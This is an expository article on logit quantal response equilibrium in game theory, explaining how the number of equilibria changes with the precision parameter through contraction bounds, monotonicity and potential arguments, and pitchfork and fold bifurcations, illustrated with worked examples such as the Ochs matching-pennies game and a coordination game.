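# Multiple equilibria in logit quantal response models: how the number of equilibria changes as choice becomes more precise

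## Nash equilibrium, noisy choice and the logit model

A logit quantal response equilibrium (logit QRE) is a solution concept in game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each person's payoff depends on what others do. Players in a logit QRE choose better actions more often than worse ones, though not always the best, and expect the same of one another. A single parameter, the precision λ, sets how closely their choices follow payoffs. At λ = 0 players choose uniformly at random, and as λ goes to infinity they approach perfect maximisation. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) proposed the concept in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* and fitted it to data from several laboratory experiments. Economists have since used it widely to fit experimental data.

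The number of these equilibria in a game depends on the precision λ. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, give an example with two players, each of whom gains from high effort only if the other makes it too. At high precision, this game has three logit equilibria: one with mostly high effort, one with mostly low effort and one in between. At low enough precision only one remains, so the model makes a single prediction.

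### Games and Nash equilibrium

A finite game consists of a set of players, a finite list of actions for each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's own actions, and a profile is a list of mixed strategies, one per player. The expected payoff of an action is the average of its payoffs, weighted by the probabilities of the other players' actions. A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which no player can raise their expected payoff by changing only their own strategy. Equivalently, every action a player uses with positive probability is a best response to the other players' strategies.

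The economist Jack Ochs had people play the following game in an experiment published in 1995. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Down** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

This game is an asymmetric version of matching pennies. Row wants to land on the diagonal, which Column wants to avoid, and Row gains more at (Up, Left) than at (Down, Right). In every cell one player would gain by switching, so any Nash equilibrium must be mixed, and players mix only when they are indifferent. Let p be the probability of Up and q the probability of Left. Row expects 4q from Up and 1 − q from Down, which are equal at q = 0.2. Column expects 1 − p from Left and p from Right, which are equal at p = 0.5. The only Nash equilibrium is (p, q) = (0.5, 0.2).

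Oddly, Row's probability depends only on Column's payoffs, because it must keep Column indifferent. If the 4 became a 9, q would fall to 0.1 and p would stay at 0.5.

### Why McKelvey and Palfrey softened the best response

Ochs's subjects did not behave like that. He ran the game with top payoffs of 1, 4 and 9, and as Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, recount, people in the role of Row chose Up more often when Up offered them more. In the version above, according to the figures in a computational notebook by Turocy (2016), in *Doing statistical game theory*, the share choosing Up was 52.7% in the first sixteen rounds, 57.3% in the next sixteen and 61.0% in the sixteen after that. (It dropped to 45.5% in the last four.)

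Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) point out in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* that the size of a payoff difference is irrelevant under Nash's assumption of exact best response. An action that is slightly worse than the best one gets probability zero, just like one that is far worse. Psychologists had long known that people do not discriminate so sharply. Subjects asked to name the brighter of two lights seldom err when the difference is large, but do little better than chance when it is small. Exact best response also creates a statistical problem, because a theory that gives an action probability zero is rejected the first time anyone takes that action.

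McKelvey and Palfrey put this kind of noisy choice inside the equilibrium, so that players respond to one another's noise. The result can differ greatly from the Nash equilibrium with random error added. In a pricing experiment described in the 2018 primer by Goeree and colleagues, two sellers chose prices between 60 and 160, and the one with the higher price sold less. Undercutting always pays, so the Nash price is 60 however small the penalty for having the higher price. Prices averaged just under 70 with a heavy penalty and 121 with a light one. A logit equilibrium with a precision estimated from an earlier, different experiment gave 78 and 128. High prices chosen by mistake make other high prices less costly, which in turn makes high prices more likely.

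The evidence for the logit model from matching pennies is weaker than it looked in 1995. The 2002 paper by Goeree and colleagues found that the model overpredicts the effect of Row's own payoff unless it also allows for risk aversion. In a later experiment, *Revisiting the Asymmetric Matching Pennies Contradiction in China*, Row players showed no strong own-payoff effect, and play was substantially closer to Nash equilibrium.

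### The logit rule and two ways to derive it

Suppose a player has actions 1, …, J with expected payoffs u₁, …, u_J. The logit rule gives action j the probability

$$p_j = \frac{\exp(\lambda u_j)}{\sum_{k=1}^{J}\exp(\lambda u_k)}.$$

Every action gets positive probability, better actions get more, and the ratio of any two probabilities depends only on the payoff difference: $p_j/p_k = \exp[\lambda(u_j-u_k)]$. With two actions, the better one has a probability of 73% when λ times the payoff difference is 1, 88% when it is 2, and 98% when it is 4.

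The first derivation treats players as maximisers whose payoffs contain something that an observer cannot see. Action j is worth $u_j + \varepsilon_j/\lambda$, where the shocks ε are independent draws from the extreme value (Gumbel) distribution, whose cumulative distribution function is $\exp(-e^{-x})$. The player sees the shocks and takes the best action. Given ε_j = x, action j beats action k with probability $\exp(-e^{-x-\lambda(u_j-u_k)})$. Multiplying these probabilities over all rivals, weighting by the density of x and integrating gives

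$$p_j=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-x}\exp\Big(-e^{-x}\sum_k e^{\lambda(u_k-u_j)}\Big)dx=\frac{1}{\sum_k e^{\lambda(u_k-u_j)}},$$

which is the logit rule again (the substitution t = e^(−x) does the integral). The economist Daniel McFadden made the same formula the workhorse of discrete choice statistics, as *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (2025) notes. The variance of the scaled shock is π²/(6λ²), so its standard deviation is about 1.28/λ: high precision just means small shocks.

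The shocks may represent errors of perception or private tastes such as envy or altruism. If they represent tastes, nobody is making a mistake. McKelvey and Palfrey's *A Statistical Theory of Equilibrium in Games* (1996) demonstrates an equivalence between quantal response equilibrium and games whose payoffs have such private disturbances.

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that, without the assumption that shocks are independent and identically distributed, a QRE can reproduce any behaviour in any normal form game. Goeree and colleagues (2005) give an example with two actions worth 1 and 2. The better action receives no shock, while the worse one receives a shock of +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1. The mean shock is zero, yet the player picks the worse action nine times in ten. The logit form excludes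 such cases and makes counting equilibria a well-posed question.

The second derivation has no shocks in it. Let the player choose the probabilities directly, to maximise

$$\sum_j p_j u_j-\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_j p_j\ln p_j .$$

The second term is the entropy of the mixed strategy divided by λ. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, so the player trades payoff against randomness, with a weight of 1/λ on randomness. Setting the derivative with respect to p_j equal to a common multiplier (the probabilities must sum to 1) gives ln p_j = λu_j + constant, which is the logit rule. The objective is strictly concave, so this is the only maximum. Bland and Turocy (2024), in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, describe the underlying assumption as players getting utility from randomising itself. The result is useful even if no one has such a preference,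 because it makes a logit QRE an exact Nash equilibrium of a slightly different game. *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Non-Monotone Games over the Simplex* (2025) uses this characterisation as its definition, and *An adjusted payoff-based procedure for normal form games* (2011) has a version in which each player has their own precision.

### Logit equilibrium as a fixed point

In a game the payoffs u_j are not given in advance. They depend on what the others do, and the others are applying the logit rule too. A logit QRE at precision λ is a profile π that satisfies

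$$\pi_{ij}=\frac{\exp[\lambda u_{ij}(\pi)]}{\sum_k \exp[\lambda u_{ik}(\pi)]}$$

for every player i and action j, where u_ij(π) is what player i expects from action j when the others play π. If everyone expects π, the logit responses to that expectation reproduce π. Beliefs are therefore exactly right on average, and only the responses are noisy. No player could learn from further observation that the others behave differently from what they had supposed.

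Such a profile always exists, as the appendix of *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) proves in a few lines. The map from each profile to the profile of logit responses to it is continuous, because expected payoffs and exponentials are continuous, and it sends the set of profiles into itself. That set is closed, bounded and convex, so by Brouwer's theorem the map has at least one fixed point, meaning a profile that it leaves unchanged. The proof does not show that there is only one.

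At λ = 0 every exponential equals 1, so each player chooses each of their actions with equal probability, whatever the payoffs. This uniform profile is the only equilibrium at λ = 0.

McKelvey and Palfrey proved that if a sequence of logit equilibria converges to a profile π* as λ goes to infinity, then π* is a Nash equilibrium. Suppose a player's action j is worse than action k against π* by an amount d > 0. Expected payoffs are continuous, so once the sequence is near π*, j is worse by at least d/2. The ratio of j's probability to k's is then at most exp(−λd/2), which goes to zero. Only best responses therefore have positive probability in the limit, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

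Not every Nash equilibrium is a limit of logit equilibria. Suppose both players get 1 if both choose A, and 0 otherwise. Both choosing B is a Nash equilibrium, since neither can gain by switching alone. But A never has a lower expected payoff than B, so under the logit rule each player chooses A with probability at least one half at every λ, and no sequence of logit equilibria can converge to both players choosing B. McKelvey and Palfrey also showed that in almost all games the curve of equilibria starting from uniform play leads to a single Nash equilibrium as λ grows.

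### The units of precision

Precision λ always appears multiplied by a payoff, so multiplying every payoff by 10 has the same effect on the equilibria as multiplying λ by 10. Bland and Turocy describe λ as being in units of inverse utility. For example, a precision of 1.5 with payoffs in cents is equivalent to a precision of 150 with payoffs in dollars. Calling λ "high" is therefore meaningful only relative to a stated payoff difference. Adding a constant to all of a player's payoffs does not change the equilibria, because the constant cancels from the ratio.

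Taken literally, this scaling implies that people who play for ten times the money behave as if they were ten times as precise. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber tested this prediction in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games* (2000), using asymmetric games with a single mixed equilibrium, and found little support for it. The scaling follows from the equations, but whether a person's λ stays the same when the stakes change is an empirical question, so one should check a value of λ from one experiment before using it in another.

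### A fixed point computed

Turocy computed logit equilibria for the Ochs game, following McKelvey and Palfrey in converting the payoffs to 1982 US cents. One unit is worth 0.2785 cents to Row and 1.1141 cents to Column (the two roles had different exchange rates). Row's advantage from Up is then 1.114q − 0.2785(1 − q), and Column's advantage from Left is 1.1141(1 − 2p). The equilibrium conditions are

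$$p=\frac{1}{1+\exp[-\lambda(1.3925q-0.2785)]},\qquad q=\frac{1}{1+\exp[-1.1141\lambda(1-2p)]}.$$

With λ = 1.5 and a starting guess of q = 0.5, the first equation gives p = 0.652, and putting that into the second gives q = 0.376. Repeating the two steps gives p = 0.591 and q = 0.425, then p = 0.615 and q = 0.405. The swings shrink, and the values converge to p = 0.608 and q = 0.411.

At λ = 3.306 the same recipe breaks down. From q = 0.5 it produces 0.10, then 0.70, then 0.05. An equilibrium exists all the same, and trapping it between two guesses works: a guess of q = 0.30 comes back as 0.303, which is too high, and a guess of 0.31 comes back as 0.286, which is too low. The solution is p = 0.614 and q = 0.301. (Turocy warns against repeated substitution for this reason, and his software follows the curve of equilibria from λ = 0 instead.)

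| λ | Probability of Up | Probability of Left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.608 | 0.411 |
| 3.306 | 0.614 | 0.301 |
| ∞ (Nash) | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The larger of the two finite values best fits rounds 33 to 48 of Ochs's experiment, where people chose Up 61.0% of the time and Left 30.2%. Nash equilibrium best fits the last four rounds.

As λ grows, Row's probability of Up rises above one half and then falls back toward it. Column responds to Row's more frequent choice of Up by moving to Right, but too noisily to remove Row's advantage from Up. At higher λ, a smaller payoff advantage sustains the same behaviour. For Column to keep choosing Left a fifth of the time, λ times the difference between Column's payoffs from Left and Right (Left minus Right) has to approach ln(0.2/0.8), about −1.39, so for large λ the probability of Up exceeds one half by roughly 0.62/λ.

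The Ochs game has exactly one logit equilibrium at every λ because Row's response rises with q while Column's falls with p, so the two curves cross only once. In a coordination game both curves rise, so they can cross several times.

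## Why there is only one equilibrium at low precision

Response curves can cross several times only if they are steep, and at low precision they are nearly flat. Take a symmetric game with two actions, in which the payoff advantage of the first action is mp − c when a share p of the others choose it. The number m is the payoff slope, the amount by which the advantage grows as p goes from 0 to 1. The logit response to p is

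$$r(p)=\frac{1}{1+\exp[-\lambda(mp-c)]},$$

and its slope is λm·r(1 − r). Since r(1 − r) never exceeds 1/4, the slope never exceeds λm/4. If λ is below 4/m, the curve is therefore everywhere flatter than the diagonal r = p. It starts above the diagonal and ends below it, so it crosses exactly once.

The same reasoning works in every finite game, with distances between profiles in place of slopes.

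### The contraction argument

Let F(x) be the profile of logit responses to x, and let ‖x − y‖ be the Euclidean distance between two profiles. Suppose F is a contraction, meaning that it always brings profiles closer together, with ‖F(x) − F(y)‖ ≤ q‖x − y‖ for some fixed q below 1. If x and y are both equilibria, then F(x) = x and F(y) = y, so the inequality becomes ‖x − y‖ ≤ q‖x − y‖. Since q is below 1, this is possible only if x = y. At least one equilibrium exists by Brouwer's theorem, so there is exactly one.

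To show that F is a contraction at low λ, we first bound how much a change in play can change expected payoffs. Expected payoffs are sums of products of probabilities, so there is a number K, which depends only on the game, such that moving from x to y changes the list of expected payoffs by at most K‖x − y‖.

Next comes the effect of payoffs on responses. Differentiating the logit rule gives

$$\frac{\partial p_j}{\partial u_k}=\begin{cases}\lambda p_j(1-p_j) & k=j\\ -\lambda p_jp_k & k\neq j.\end{cases}$$

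Apart from the factor λ, this matrix is the covariance matrix of a categorical distribution, a single random draw that lands on action j with probability p_j. The largest factor by which the covariance matrix can stretch a payoff change is the maximum variance of v_j over vectors v of length 1, with j drawn from p. Wang (2026), in *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points*, shows that this variance is at most 1/2, because a variance is at most a quarter of the squared range and (v_i − v_j)² ≤ 2(v_i² + v_j²) ≤ 2. It reaches 1/2 when two actions each have probability 1/2 and their payoffs move by equal amounts in opposite directions. With the factor λ included, a payoff change of size d moves the response by at most λd/2.

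Putting the two effects together,

$$\|F(x)-F(y)\|\le\frac{\lambda K}{2}\,\|x-y\|,$$

and F is a contraction whenever λ < 2/K. Since K is finite, every finite game has a range of precisions, starting at zero, with a single equilibrium.

A contraction also makes repeated substitution converge from any starting guess, because each round multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by at most q. In the Ochs game, K is 1.1141 and 2/K is about 1.80, so convergence was guaranteed at λ = 1.5 but not at λ = 3.306, where repeated substitution failed to converge. The game still has only one equilibrium at λ = 3.306, so the failure of the contraction property does not imply that a second equilibrium exists.

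### How far the guarantee reaches

Wang's theorem concerns affine logit systems, in which expected payoffs are a linear function of the probabilities, u = Wx + b. Every two-player game has this form, and so does any game in which a player's payoff is a sum of payoffs from two-player games. (With three or more players, payoffs can contain products of the others' probabilities. The general argument above still applies to them, but this theorem does not.)

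For affine systems one can take K to be a matrix norm, the largest factor by which a matrix stretches a vector. The relevant matrix is not quite W. Probabilities sum to 1, so the differences between two profiles sum to 0, and W matters only for such differences. Raising the payoffs of all actions equally leaves the responses unchanged, so one can also subtract the average payoff change. Let Π be the operation that subtracts a vector's mean from each of its entries. Wang proved that there is exactly one equilibrium if

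$$\lambda\,\|\Pi W\Pi\|<2 .$$

The older condition, λ‖W‖ < 1, was stricter than necessary. It allowed for the logit response changing by up to λ times a change in payoffs, when the most it can change is λ/2 times, and it included parts of W that cannot affect anyone's choice. Wang notes that the factor of one half was already known; the new result is a uniqueness theorem for these systems that uses it. In Wang's trials with random 32 × 32 matrices, the range of precisions with guaranteed uniqueness roughly doubled for ordinary Gaussian matrices and grew by much more when the matrices also contained common shifts in payoffs.

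The constant 2 is the largest that works for all games. Suppose a player with two actions gets −1 after meeting someone who chose the other action, and 0 otherwise. The projected norm ‖ΠWΠ‖ is then 1, so the guarantee of uniqueness ends at λ = 2. This game has one equilibrium up to λ = 2 and three at every higher precision.

The constant stays at 2 for any number of players, though the norm may grow as each player interacts with more others. Suppose everyone in a network plays the same symmetric two-action game with each of k neighbours, uses one strategy against all of them and adds up the payoffs. If the payoff slope of each pairwise game is m > 0, Wang's condition becomes λ < 4/(km). In a ring, each player has two neighbours, so λ < 2/m guarantees a unique equilibrium for any number of players. *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (2024) also gives conditions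 for a unique equilibrium that depend on the game and the network structure but not on the number of players.

### Feedback that reinforces and feedback that dampens

The contraction argument depends only on the strength of the feedback, but its direction matters too. An action that becomes less attractive as more people take it should not create extra equilibria the way a fashion does. *On the uniqueness of quantal response equilibria and its application to network games* (Melo, 2022) takes direction into account by treating an equilibrium as the solution of a variational inequality, the condition that no feasible change of strategy points in an improving direction. The paper also covers nested logit and related models, which allow the shocks to similar actions to be correlated. *Convergence and Connectivity* (2025) restates the result for networks of two-player games and uses monotonicity,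 the property that makes the solution unique.

For the logit rule one can derive the uniqueness condition directly. Suppose x and y are both equilibria at precision λ. The logit rule gives ln x_ij = λu_ij(x) + constant for each action j of player i, and the same for y. Subtract the two equations, multiply by x_ij − y_ij, and add up over all actions and players. The constants drop out because the differences sum to zero, which leaves

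$$\sum_{i,j}(x_{ij}-y_{ij})(\ln x_{ij}-\ln y_{ij})=\lambda\sum_{i,j}(x_{ij}-y_{ij})\big(u_{ij}(x)-u_{ij}(y)\big).$$

The left side is positive unless x = y, because the logarithm is increasing. The sum on the right is positive when the actions that gain probability also tend to gain payoff. If this sum is zero or negative for every pair of profiles, the game is monotone and cannot have more than one logit equilibrium at any precision.

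If reinforcement is present but limited, the equilibrium is still unique at low enough precision. Wang proves an inequality for entropy which implies that the left side is at least 2‖x − y‖². So if the sum on the right is at most κ‖x − y‖² for some positive κ, the equilibrium is unique when λκ < 2. The constant is again 2, but dampening feedback no longer makes the condition harder to satisfy.

### A game in which the guarantee falls far short

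Consider a symmetric coordination game with actions A and B. A player who chooses A gets 4 against A and 0 against B. A player who chooses B gets 3 against A and 2 against B. So

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\3&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Two probabilities can change only in the direction (1, −1), so the projected norm depends only on what W does to that vector. W maps it to (4, 1), and subtracting the mean leaves (1.5, −1.5), which is 1.5 times the original vector. The projected norm is therefore 1.5, and Wang's condition guarantees a single equilibrium for λ below 4/3. The older condition uses the full norm, about 5.16, and guarantees a single equilibrium only for λ below 0.19. The next section derives the true critical precision, which is about 3.11.

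The gap arises because the response curve is steepest at a point where it is nowhere near the diagonal. A's advantage is 3p − 2, so players are indifferent, and most sensitive to payoffs, when p = 2/3. At λ = 2 the curve has a slope of 1.5 there, too steep for a contraction. Here are some of its values at that precision:

| Share choosing A | Logit response |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.27 |
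| 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 1.00 | 0.88 |

At λ = 2, the curve meets the diagonal only once, near 0.02. After that it doesn't rise enough to reach the diagonal again, so there is only one equilibrium.

Wang's condition does not account for this, because it depends only on ΠWΠ and not on how strongly the game as a whole favours one action. Suppose A's payoff were half a point higher against either action. Its advantage would become 3p − 1.5, so players would be indifferent at p = 1/2, but ΠWΠ would not change. In that game, the extra equilibria appear as soon as λ exceeds 4/3. Since ΠWΠ is the same in both games, Wang's condition can guarantee a single equilibrium only up to λ = 4/3 in either.

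### Games with one equilibrium at every precision

In a two-player zero-sum game, let A be Row's payoff matrix, so that Column's payoffs are −A. For any two strategy profiles, let d₁ be the difference between Row's strategies and d₂ the difference between Column's. Row's part of the sum on the right of the equation above is d₁ᵀAd₂, and Column's is −d₂ᵀAᵀd₁, which is the same number with the opposite sign. The sum is therefore zero, and the game has one logit equilibrium at every λ. It may have many Nash equilibria. For example, if all payoffs are zero, every profile is a Nash equilibrium, but only uniform play is a logit equilibrium.

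Another group consists of certain potential games. A potential is a single function V such that, whenever one player changes strategy, V changes by as much as that player's own payoff. Anderson, Goeree and Holt (2004), in *Noisy Directional Learning and the Logit Equilibrium*, add entropy to the expected potential:

$$E[V]+\frac1\lambda\sum_i H(x_i),$$

where H(x_i) is the entropy of player i's mixed strategy. The logit equilibria are the stationary points of this function, including any low points and saddles as well as the peaks. Entropy is strictly concave. If the expected potential is concave too, the sum is strictly concave and has only one stationary point, however small the weight on entropy.

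Linear public goods games are a simple case. Each player keeps whatever they do not contribute and receives a fixed fraction of the total contributed. The benefit of contributing another unit does not depend on what the others give, so the expected potential is linear in the probabilities. There is no feedback, because each player's logit response is the same whatever the others do.

There is also one equilibrium at every λ when a large population of commuters chooses among several roads, each of which gets slower as more of them take it. This follows from Wang's version of the potential argument, because the largest eigenvalue of ΠWΠ is not positive. With just two drivers and two roads, the result depends on whether the drivers have to use the same strategy. If they may differ, the potential contains a product of their two probabilities, which makes it saddle-shaped rather than concave.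 At high precision there are then additional equilibria in which one driver mostly takes the first road and the other mostly takes the second.

The equilibrium is also unique when the players can be ordered so that each player's payoffs depend only on their own choice and the choices of earlier players. The logit rule alone determines the first player's probabilities, the second player's follow from the first's, and so on. A norm condition can fail in such a game because the norm may be large even though there is no feedback between players.

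### A continuum of Nash equilibria but one logit equilibrium

In the minimum-effort game, each player chooses an effort from an interval and receives the lowest effort in the group minus c times their own effort, with c between 0 and 1. Every common effort level is a Nash equilibrium, so the game has a continuum of them. A player who raises their effort alone loses c per unit because the minimum does not change, and one who lowers it alone loses 1 − c per unit because the minimum falls too. Yet Anderson, Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Minimum-effort coordination games*, found that the game has a unique logit equilibrium.

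With a continuum of efforts, the logit rule gives a probability density f, with cumulative distribution F. For two players in a symmetric equilibrium, Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An experimental study of costly coordination*, write the condition as a differential equation, which in terms of λ is

$$f'(e)=\lambda f(e)\,[1-F(e)-c].$$

The term in brackets is the marginal payoff of effort. A little more effort raises the minimum if the other player's effort is higher, which happens with probability 1 − F(e), and each extra unit of effort costs c.

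Effort is self-reinforcing here, so the arguments from monotonicity and concavity do not apply. A short calculation shows why there is still only one solution. First, the two players must have the same distribution. The equations for players 1 and 2 imply

$$\frac{d}{de}\ln\frac{f_1}{f_2}=\lambda(F_1-F_2).$$

Suppose F₁ were above F₂ on an interval of efforts, with the two equal at both ends. The ratio f₁/f₂ would then rise along the whole interval. But F₁ rises above F₂ at the start, so the ratio must be at least 1 there, and the gap closes by the end, so the ratio must be at most 1 there. This is impossible if the ratio is rising, so no such interval exists.

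With a common distribution, one can integrate the differential equation once to get

$$f=f_0+\lambda\Big[(1-c)F-\tfrac12F^2\Big],$$

where f₀ is the density at the lowest effort. Since F has to go from 0 to 1 over the allowed range of efforts, the length of that range must equal

$$\int_0^1\frac{dF}{f_0+\lambda[(1-c)F-F^2/2]}.$$

A higher f₀ makes the integral smaller, so only one f₀ gives the right length. This holds at every finite λ.

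### Why two effort levels are different

Suppose the only possible efforts are 1 and 2, as in an example that Goeree and Holt use to explain the theory. The advantage of high effort is q − c, where q is the probability that the other player chooses it, so the payoff slope is 1. At c = 1/2, the game has one logit equilibrium up to λ = 4 and three beyond that. More generally, Yi (1999) notes in *A Quantal Response Equilibrium Model of Order Statistic Games* that a finite game with several strict Nash equilibria (those in which any player who deviates alone gets a lower payoff) has several logit equilibria once λ is large enough.

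With two effort levels, a player who leaves a common level loses a fixed amount: c for moving up from 1, and 1 − c for moving down from 2. At high precision, these losses are enough to keep most choices where they are. With continuous effort, a small change barely lowers the payoff, so players spread out over nearby levels at any finite λ, and this spread causes the whole group to drift. Suppose c = 1/4 and efforts form a symmetric cluster inside the range. For a player at its centre, the other player's effort is higher with probability 1/2, so extra effort brings an expected benefit of 1/2 per unit at an effort cost of 1/4. The cluster therefore moves up until it reaches the top of the range. With c = 3/4, it moves down instead. Higher precision narrows the cluster but does not remove this imbalance between benefit and cost.

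The gap between effort levels affects the number of equilibria. If the two efforts are 1 and 1.1, the payoff slope is 0.1, and at c = 1/2 the extra equilibria appear only above λ = 40. A continuous model can poorly approximate a game with a few widely spaced choices unless λ times the spacing is small.

The shape of the payoffs also matters. Yi shows this with games in which players gain an amount a for each unit of the group's minimum effort and lose an amount that depends on their distance from it. Suppose two neighbouring effort levels are δ apart. If the penalty is b per unit of distance, the higher level is worth choosing when the other player chooses it with probability above b/(a + b), whatever the spacing. If the penalty is b times the squared distance, the required probability is bδ/(a + bδ), which goes to zero as the grid gets finer. For the quadratic penalty, Yi proves that logit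 equilibria of the continuous game converge to the highest effort as λ grows, and the same holds when the median or another order statistic replaces the minimum. In a median-effort experiment with seven levels, however, groups usually stayed near their starting median.

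## How one equilibrium becomes three in a symmetric two-action game

With two actions, counting logit equilibria comes down to one equation in one unknown. As before, write mx − c for the payoff advantage of the first action, A, over the other, B, with x now the probability of A. At an equilibrium, the logit response to x is x itself:

$$x=\frac{1}{1+\exp[-\lambda(mx-c)]}.$$

No combination of elementary functions gives x in terms of λ, but taking logarithms makes the equation much easier to handle:

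$$\ln\frac{x}{1-x}=\lambda(mx-c).$$

The left side is the log odds of A. It runs from minus infinity at x = 0, through zero at x = 1/2, to plus infinity at x = 1. The right side is a straight line with slope λm, and the equilibria are the points where the line meets the curve. Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, used this picture to count the rest points of Q-learning, a trial-and-error learning rule. With the form of action choice they studied, those rest points are the logit equilibria. (The same equation turns up in models of social interaction.)

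The equation assumes that both players use the same x. In a symmetric coordination game, where m is positive, this assumption excludes no equilibria, because every equilibrium is symmetric. If one player chose A more often than the other, the second player would face the opponent more likely to choose A, and so would have to choose A more often than the first, which is a contradiction. This argument does not hold for anti-coordination games, where m is negative, which the last part of this section covers.

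### When a second solution can appear

The slope of the log-odds curve is 1/[x(1 − x)], which is smallest at x = 1/2, where it equals 4. If λm is at most 4, the curve climbs at least as fast as the line everywhere, and they cross once. If λm is above 4, the line is steeper than the curve on a middle stretch between the two points

$$x_\pm=\frac12\left(1\pm\sqrt{1-\frac{4}{\lambda m}}\right).$$

The height of the curve above the line then rises until x₋, falls until x₊, and rises again. It equals zero at most three times, so there are never more than three equilibria.

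For the number of crossings to change, the line must touch the curve without cutting through it in the ordinary way. At such a point the two slopes are equal, so

$$\lambda m\,x(1-x)=1.$$

This has a solution only if λm is at least 4.

For three equilibria to exist, the line must be at the right height as well as steep enough. Let θ = c/m be the share of A at which players are indifferent between the two actions. In a coordination game, θ lies between 0 and 1 and is the mixed Nash equilibrium. The line is then λm(x − θ), so the number of equilibria depends only on λm and θ.

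### Exact symmetry produces a pitchfork

Suppose θ = 1/2, so that players are indifferent when the others split evenly. The line then crosses the curve at x = 1/2 at every precision λ, so an even split is always an equilibrium. The curve is flattest there, with slope 4. When λm exceeds 4, the line is steeper than the curve at this point, and because the curve falls to −∞ at one end and rises to +∞ at the other, it must cross the line again on each side. The one equilibrium therefore becomes three as λ rises past 4/m.

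To see how fast the new equilibria move away, let z = 2x − 1, which is 0 for an even split and ±1 for unanimity. The equation becomes

$$z=\tanh\left(\frac{\lambda m}{4}z\right),$$

which for m = 2 is the form that Wang uses. For small u, tanh u is about u − u³/3, so just above the critical precision the outer solutions satisfy z² ≈ 3(λm/4 − 1). They leave the centre continuously, but as a square root, which is fast at the start. When λ is 1% above the critical precision, 41% of players choose A in one outer equilibrium and 59% in the other. At 10% above, the shares are 25% and 75%. Drawn against λ, the single line splits into three prongs, hence the name pitchfork.

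The threshold is above zero because the logit response has a finite slope where players are indifferent. Zhang (2012), in *Evolutionary games and equilibrium selection*, gives an example where that slope is infinite. Players get 1 for matching and 0 otherwise, and their response moves away from 1/2 in proportion to the square root of the payoff advantage. This game has equilibria at (1 − λ)/2, 1/2 and (1 + λ)/2 for every λ above 0 and up to 1, so there is no low-precision range with only one equilibrium.

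### Every other coordination game has a fold

Now suppose θ is above 1/2, so that A is attractive only if more than half of the others choose it. (The case below 1/2 is the same with the actions relabelled.) It helps to turn the problem round, as Yang, Piliouras and Basanta (2017), in *Bifurcation Mechanism Design*, do: pick a share x and work out the precision at which it would be an equilibrium. The answer is

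$$\lambda(x)=\frac{\ln[x/(1-x)]}{m(x-\theta)}.$$

The numerator is negative for x below 1/2 and positive above it, and the denominator changes sign in the same way at θ. For any share x between 1/2 and θ, the two have opposite signs, so the formula gives a negative precision. Precision can't be negative, so no such share is an equilibrium.

The curve of equilibria therefore consists of two pieces, one on each side of the gap. The lower piece starts at x = 1/2 when λ = 0 and falls continuously toward 0 as λ grows. On the upper piece, λ(x) goes to infinity both as x falls toward θ and as x rises toward 1, so it has a minimum in between. The upper piece contributes no equilibria when λ is below that minimum, one when λ equals it, and two when λ is above it.

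This is a fold, in which two new equilibria appear together, separated by a gap from the original equilibrium, which continues without interruption. The gap closes as θ approaches 1/2, and at θ = 1/2 the curve of new equilibria joins the original branch to form the pitchfork. Yang and colleagues prove more generally that in two-player coordination games, even when the players differ in payoffs and precision, the equilibria off the main branch come in pairs at almost every precision.

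### A worked example

In the coordination game from the previous section, where A pays 4 or 0 and B pays 3 or 2, A's advantage is 3x − 2, so m = 3 and θ = 2/3. The formula for the precision becomes

$$\lambda(x)=\frac{\ln[x/(1-x)]}{3x-2}.$$

It gives 4.39 at x = 0.75, 3.47 at 0.80, 3.15 at 0.85, 3.14 at 0.90 and 3.46 at 0.95, so the minimum lies between 0.85 and 0.90. To locate it, combine the equilibrium equation with the tangency condition 3λx(1 − x) = 1. Eliminating λ leaves

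$$\ln\frac{x}{1-x}=\frac{3x-2}{3x(1-x)}.$$

Both sides are about 1.97 at x = 0.878, and the tangency condition then gives λ = 1/(3 × 0.878 × 0.122), or about 3.11. Solving the equilibrium equation at other precisions gives the whole picture:

| λ | Original equilibrium | Lower of the new pair | Upper of the new pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.196 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.020 | – | – |
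| 3 | 0.0025 | – | – |
| 3.113 | 0.0020 | 0.878 | 0.878 |
| 3.2 | 0.0017 | 0.837 | 0.917 |
| 4 | 0.0003 | 0.765 | 0.976 |
| 5 | 0.00005 | 0.735 | 0.993 |
| ∞ (Nash) | 0 | 0.667 | 1 |

When the pair appears, only 0.2% of players choose A in the original equilibrium, compared with 88% in the new one. The share choosing A in the original equilibrium falls smoothly as precision rises from 3 to 4.

The value is as high as 88%, even though players already prefer A once 67% of the others choose it, because a slight preference produces only a slight majority. At x = 0.70, A's advantage is 0.1, and with a precision of 3.11 the response is 58%, well short of 70%. At x = 0.878, the advantage is 0.634 and the response is 87.8%, which matches x. At a slightly lower precision of λ = 3, the response to 88% is 87%, the response to 87% is 86%, and the decline continues to 0.25%.

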